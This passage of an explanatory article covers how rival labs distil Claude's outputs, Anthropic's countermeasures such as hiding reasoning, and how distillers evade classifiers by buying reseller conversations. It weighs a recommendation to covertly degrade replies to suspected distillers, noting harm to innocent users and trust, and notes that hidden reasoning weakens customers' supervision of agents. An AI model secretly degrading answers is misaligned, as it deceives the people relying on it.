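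Hiding the reasoning guards against distillation but makes it harder for customers to supervise AI agents, a problem that better tools can't solve. O’Shei objected that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them for this supervision, since the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. For example, it may reveal a mistake several steps before the agent deletes the wrong database. A summary may preserve the warning, but customers can't check what it left out.

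Anthropic said publicly that turning away distillers had also cost it meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens, according to Wallstreetcn. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $5 million. Some of that money might have been lost anyway, because the owners of stolen cards can reclaim their payments. Anthropic acknowledged that incentives in the industry often discourage such measures. Defences are expensive, and distillers are paying customers. But the company also has a strong commercial reason to keep competitors from copying its best product.

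### Distillers can go elsewhere

A distiller that can't get Claude's reasoning may turn to another company's model, as Zhipu did when it gave up on Claude Fable. Anthropic cited this risk as a reason for other developers and platforms to build similar defences. Zhipu's switch was a success from Anthropic's point of view, but it may have done little to limit what Chinese labs can build with the help of American models.

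How much a lab loses by switching from Claude to another model depends on what it needs the model for. Nathan Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that developers can do much of this kind of data work with many different APIs. Cleaning a dataset or grading simple answers doesn't require the best model. A lab that wants to improve at long coding tasks would lose more if Claude is clearly better at them than the alternatives. It could also use an earlier Claude model. Preserved thinking does not cover Opus 4.6 or 4.7, the models whose reasoning Alibaba targeted, although other safeguards may cover them.

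Labs can also get around these countermeasures by buying conversations that resellers' ordinary customers have already had with Claude. Buying them requires no request to Claude from the lab, so no classifier can catch the purchase. If the labs switched from running accounts to buying these conversations, Anthropic would record fewer distillation campaigns even though the labs were still training on Claude's answers.

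### Altering replies to suspected distillers

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended going further by subtly altering replies to suspected distillers. A distiller whose account is banned knows that Anthropic has found it, but one that receives altered replies gets no warning, so it keeps paying for degraded data and may discover the problem only after training a disappointing model.

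A model usually has several suitable words to choose from at each step, so a provider can alter the reply mildly by steering that choice towards text that reads normally but trains a student model poorly. A harsher alteration puts mistakes into the reply. Even mild steering risks making the answer worse for the reader, and the risk grows as the text moves further from what the model would have written.

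Giving a wrongly suspected customer slightly worse replies could do more harm than a ban. A banned company knows it has lost its account and can appeal, but a company that receives slightly worse code may install it and spend weeks looking for the fault without ever suspecting its supplier. Acting on single flags from the classifier in the earlier example would alter about 1,000 legitimate replies for every 95 that went to an attacker.

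Altered replies could reach innocent people even when the provider has correctly identified an account as a lab's. Anthropic found that many of the conversations that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed into Claude came from users of model-routing services popular in the United States and Europe. If Anthropic had put errors into the replies to punish the labs, some would have reached engineers or office workers using those services.

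Secretly altering answers could also make other customers trust the service less, because those who know that a provider sometimes degrades answers on purpose have reason to wonder about every bad one they get. Preserved thinking is more open, since a developer who changes an earlier message gets an error or a note of which reasoning the API removed. A provider that followed the agencies' advice could limit the harm by acting only on evidence pooled over many requests, changing the style of replies but not their correctness, and having a person review each case.
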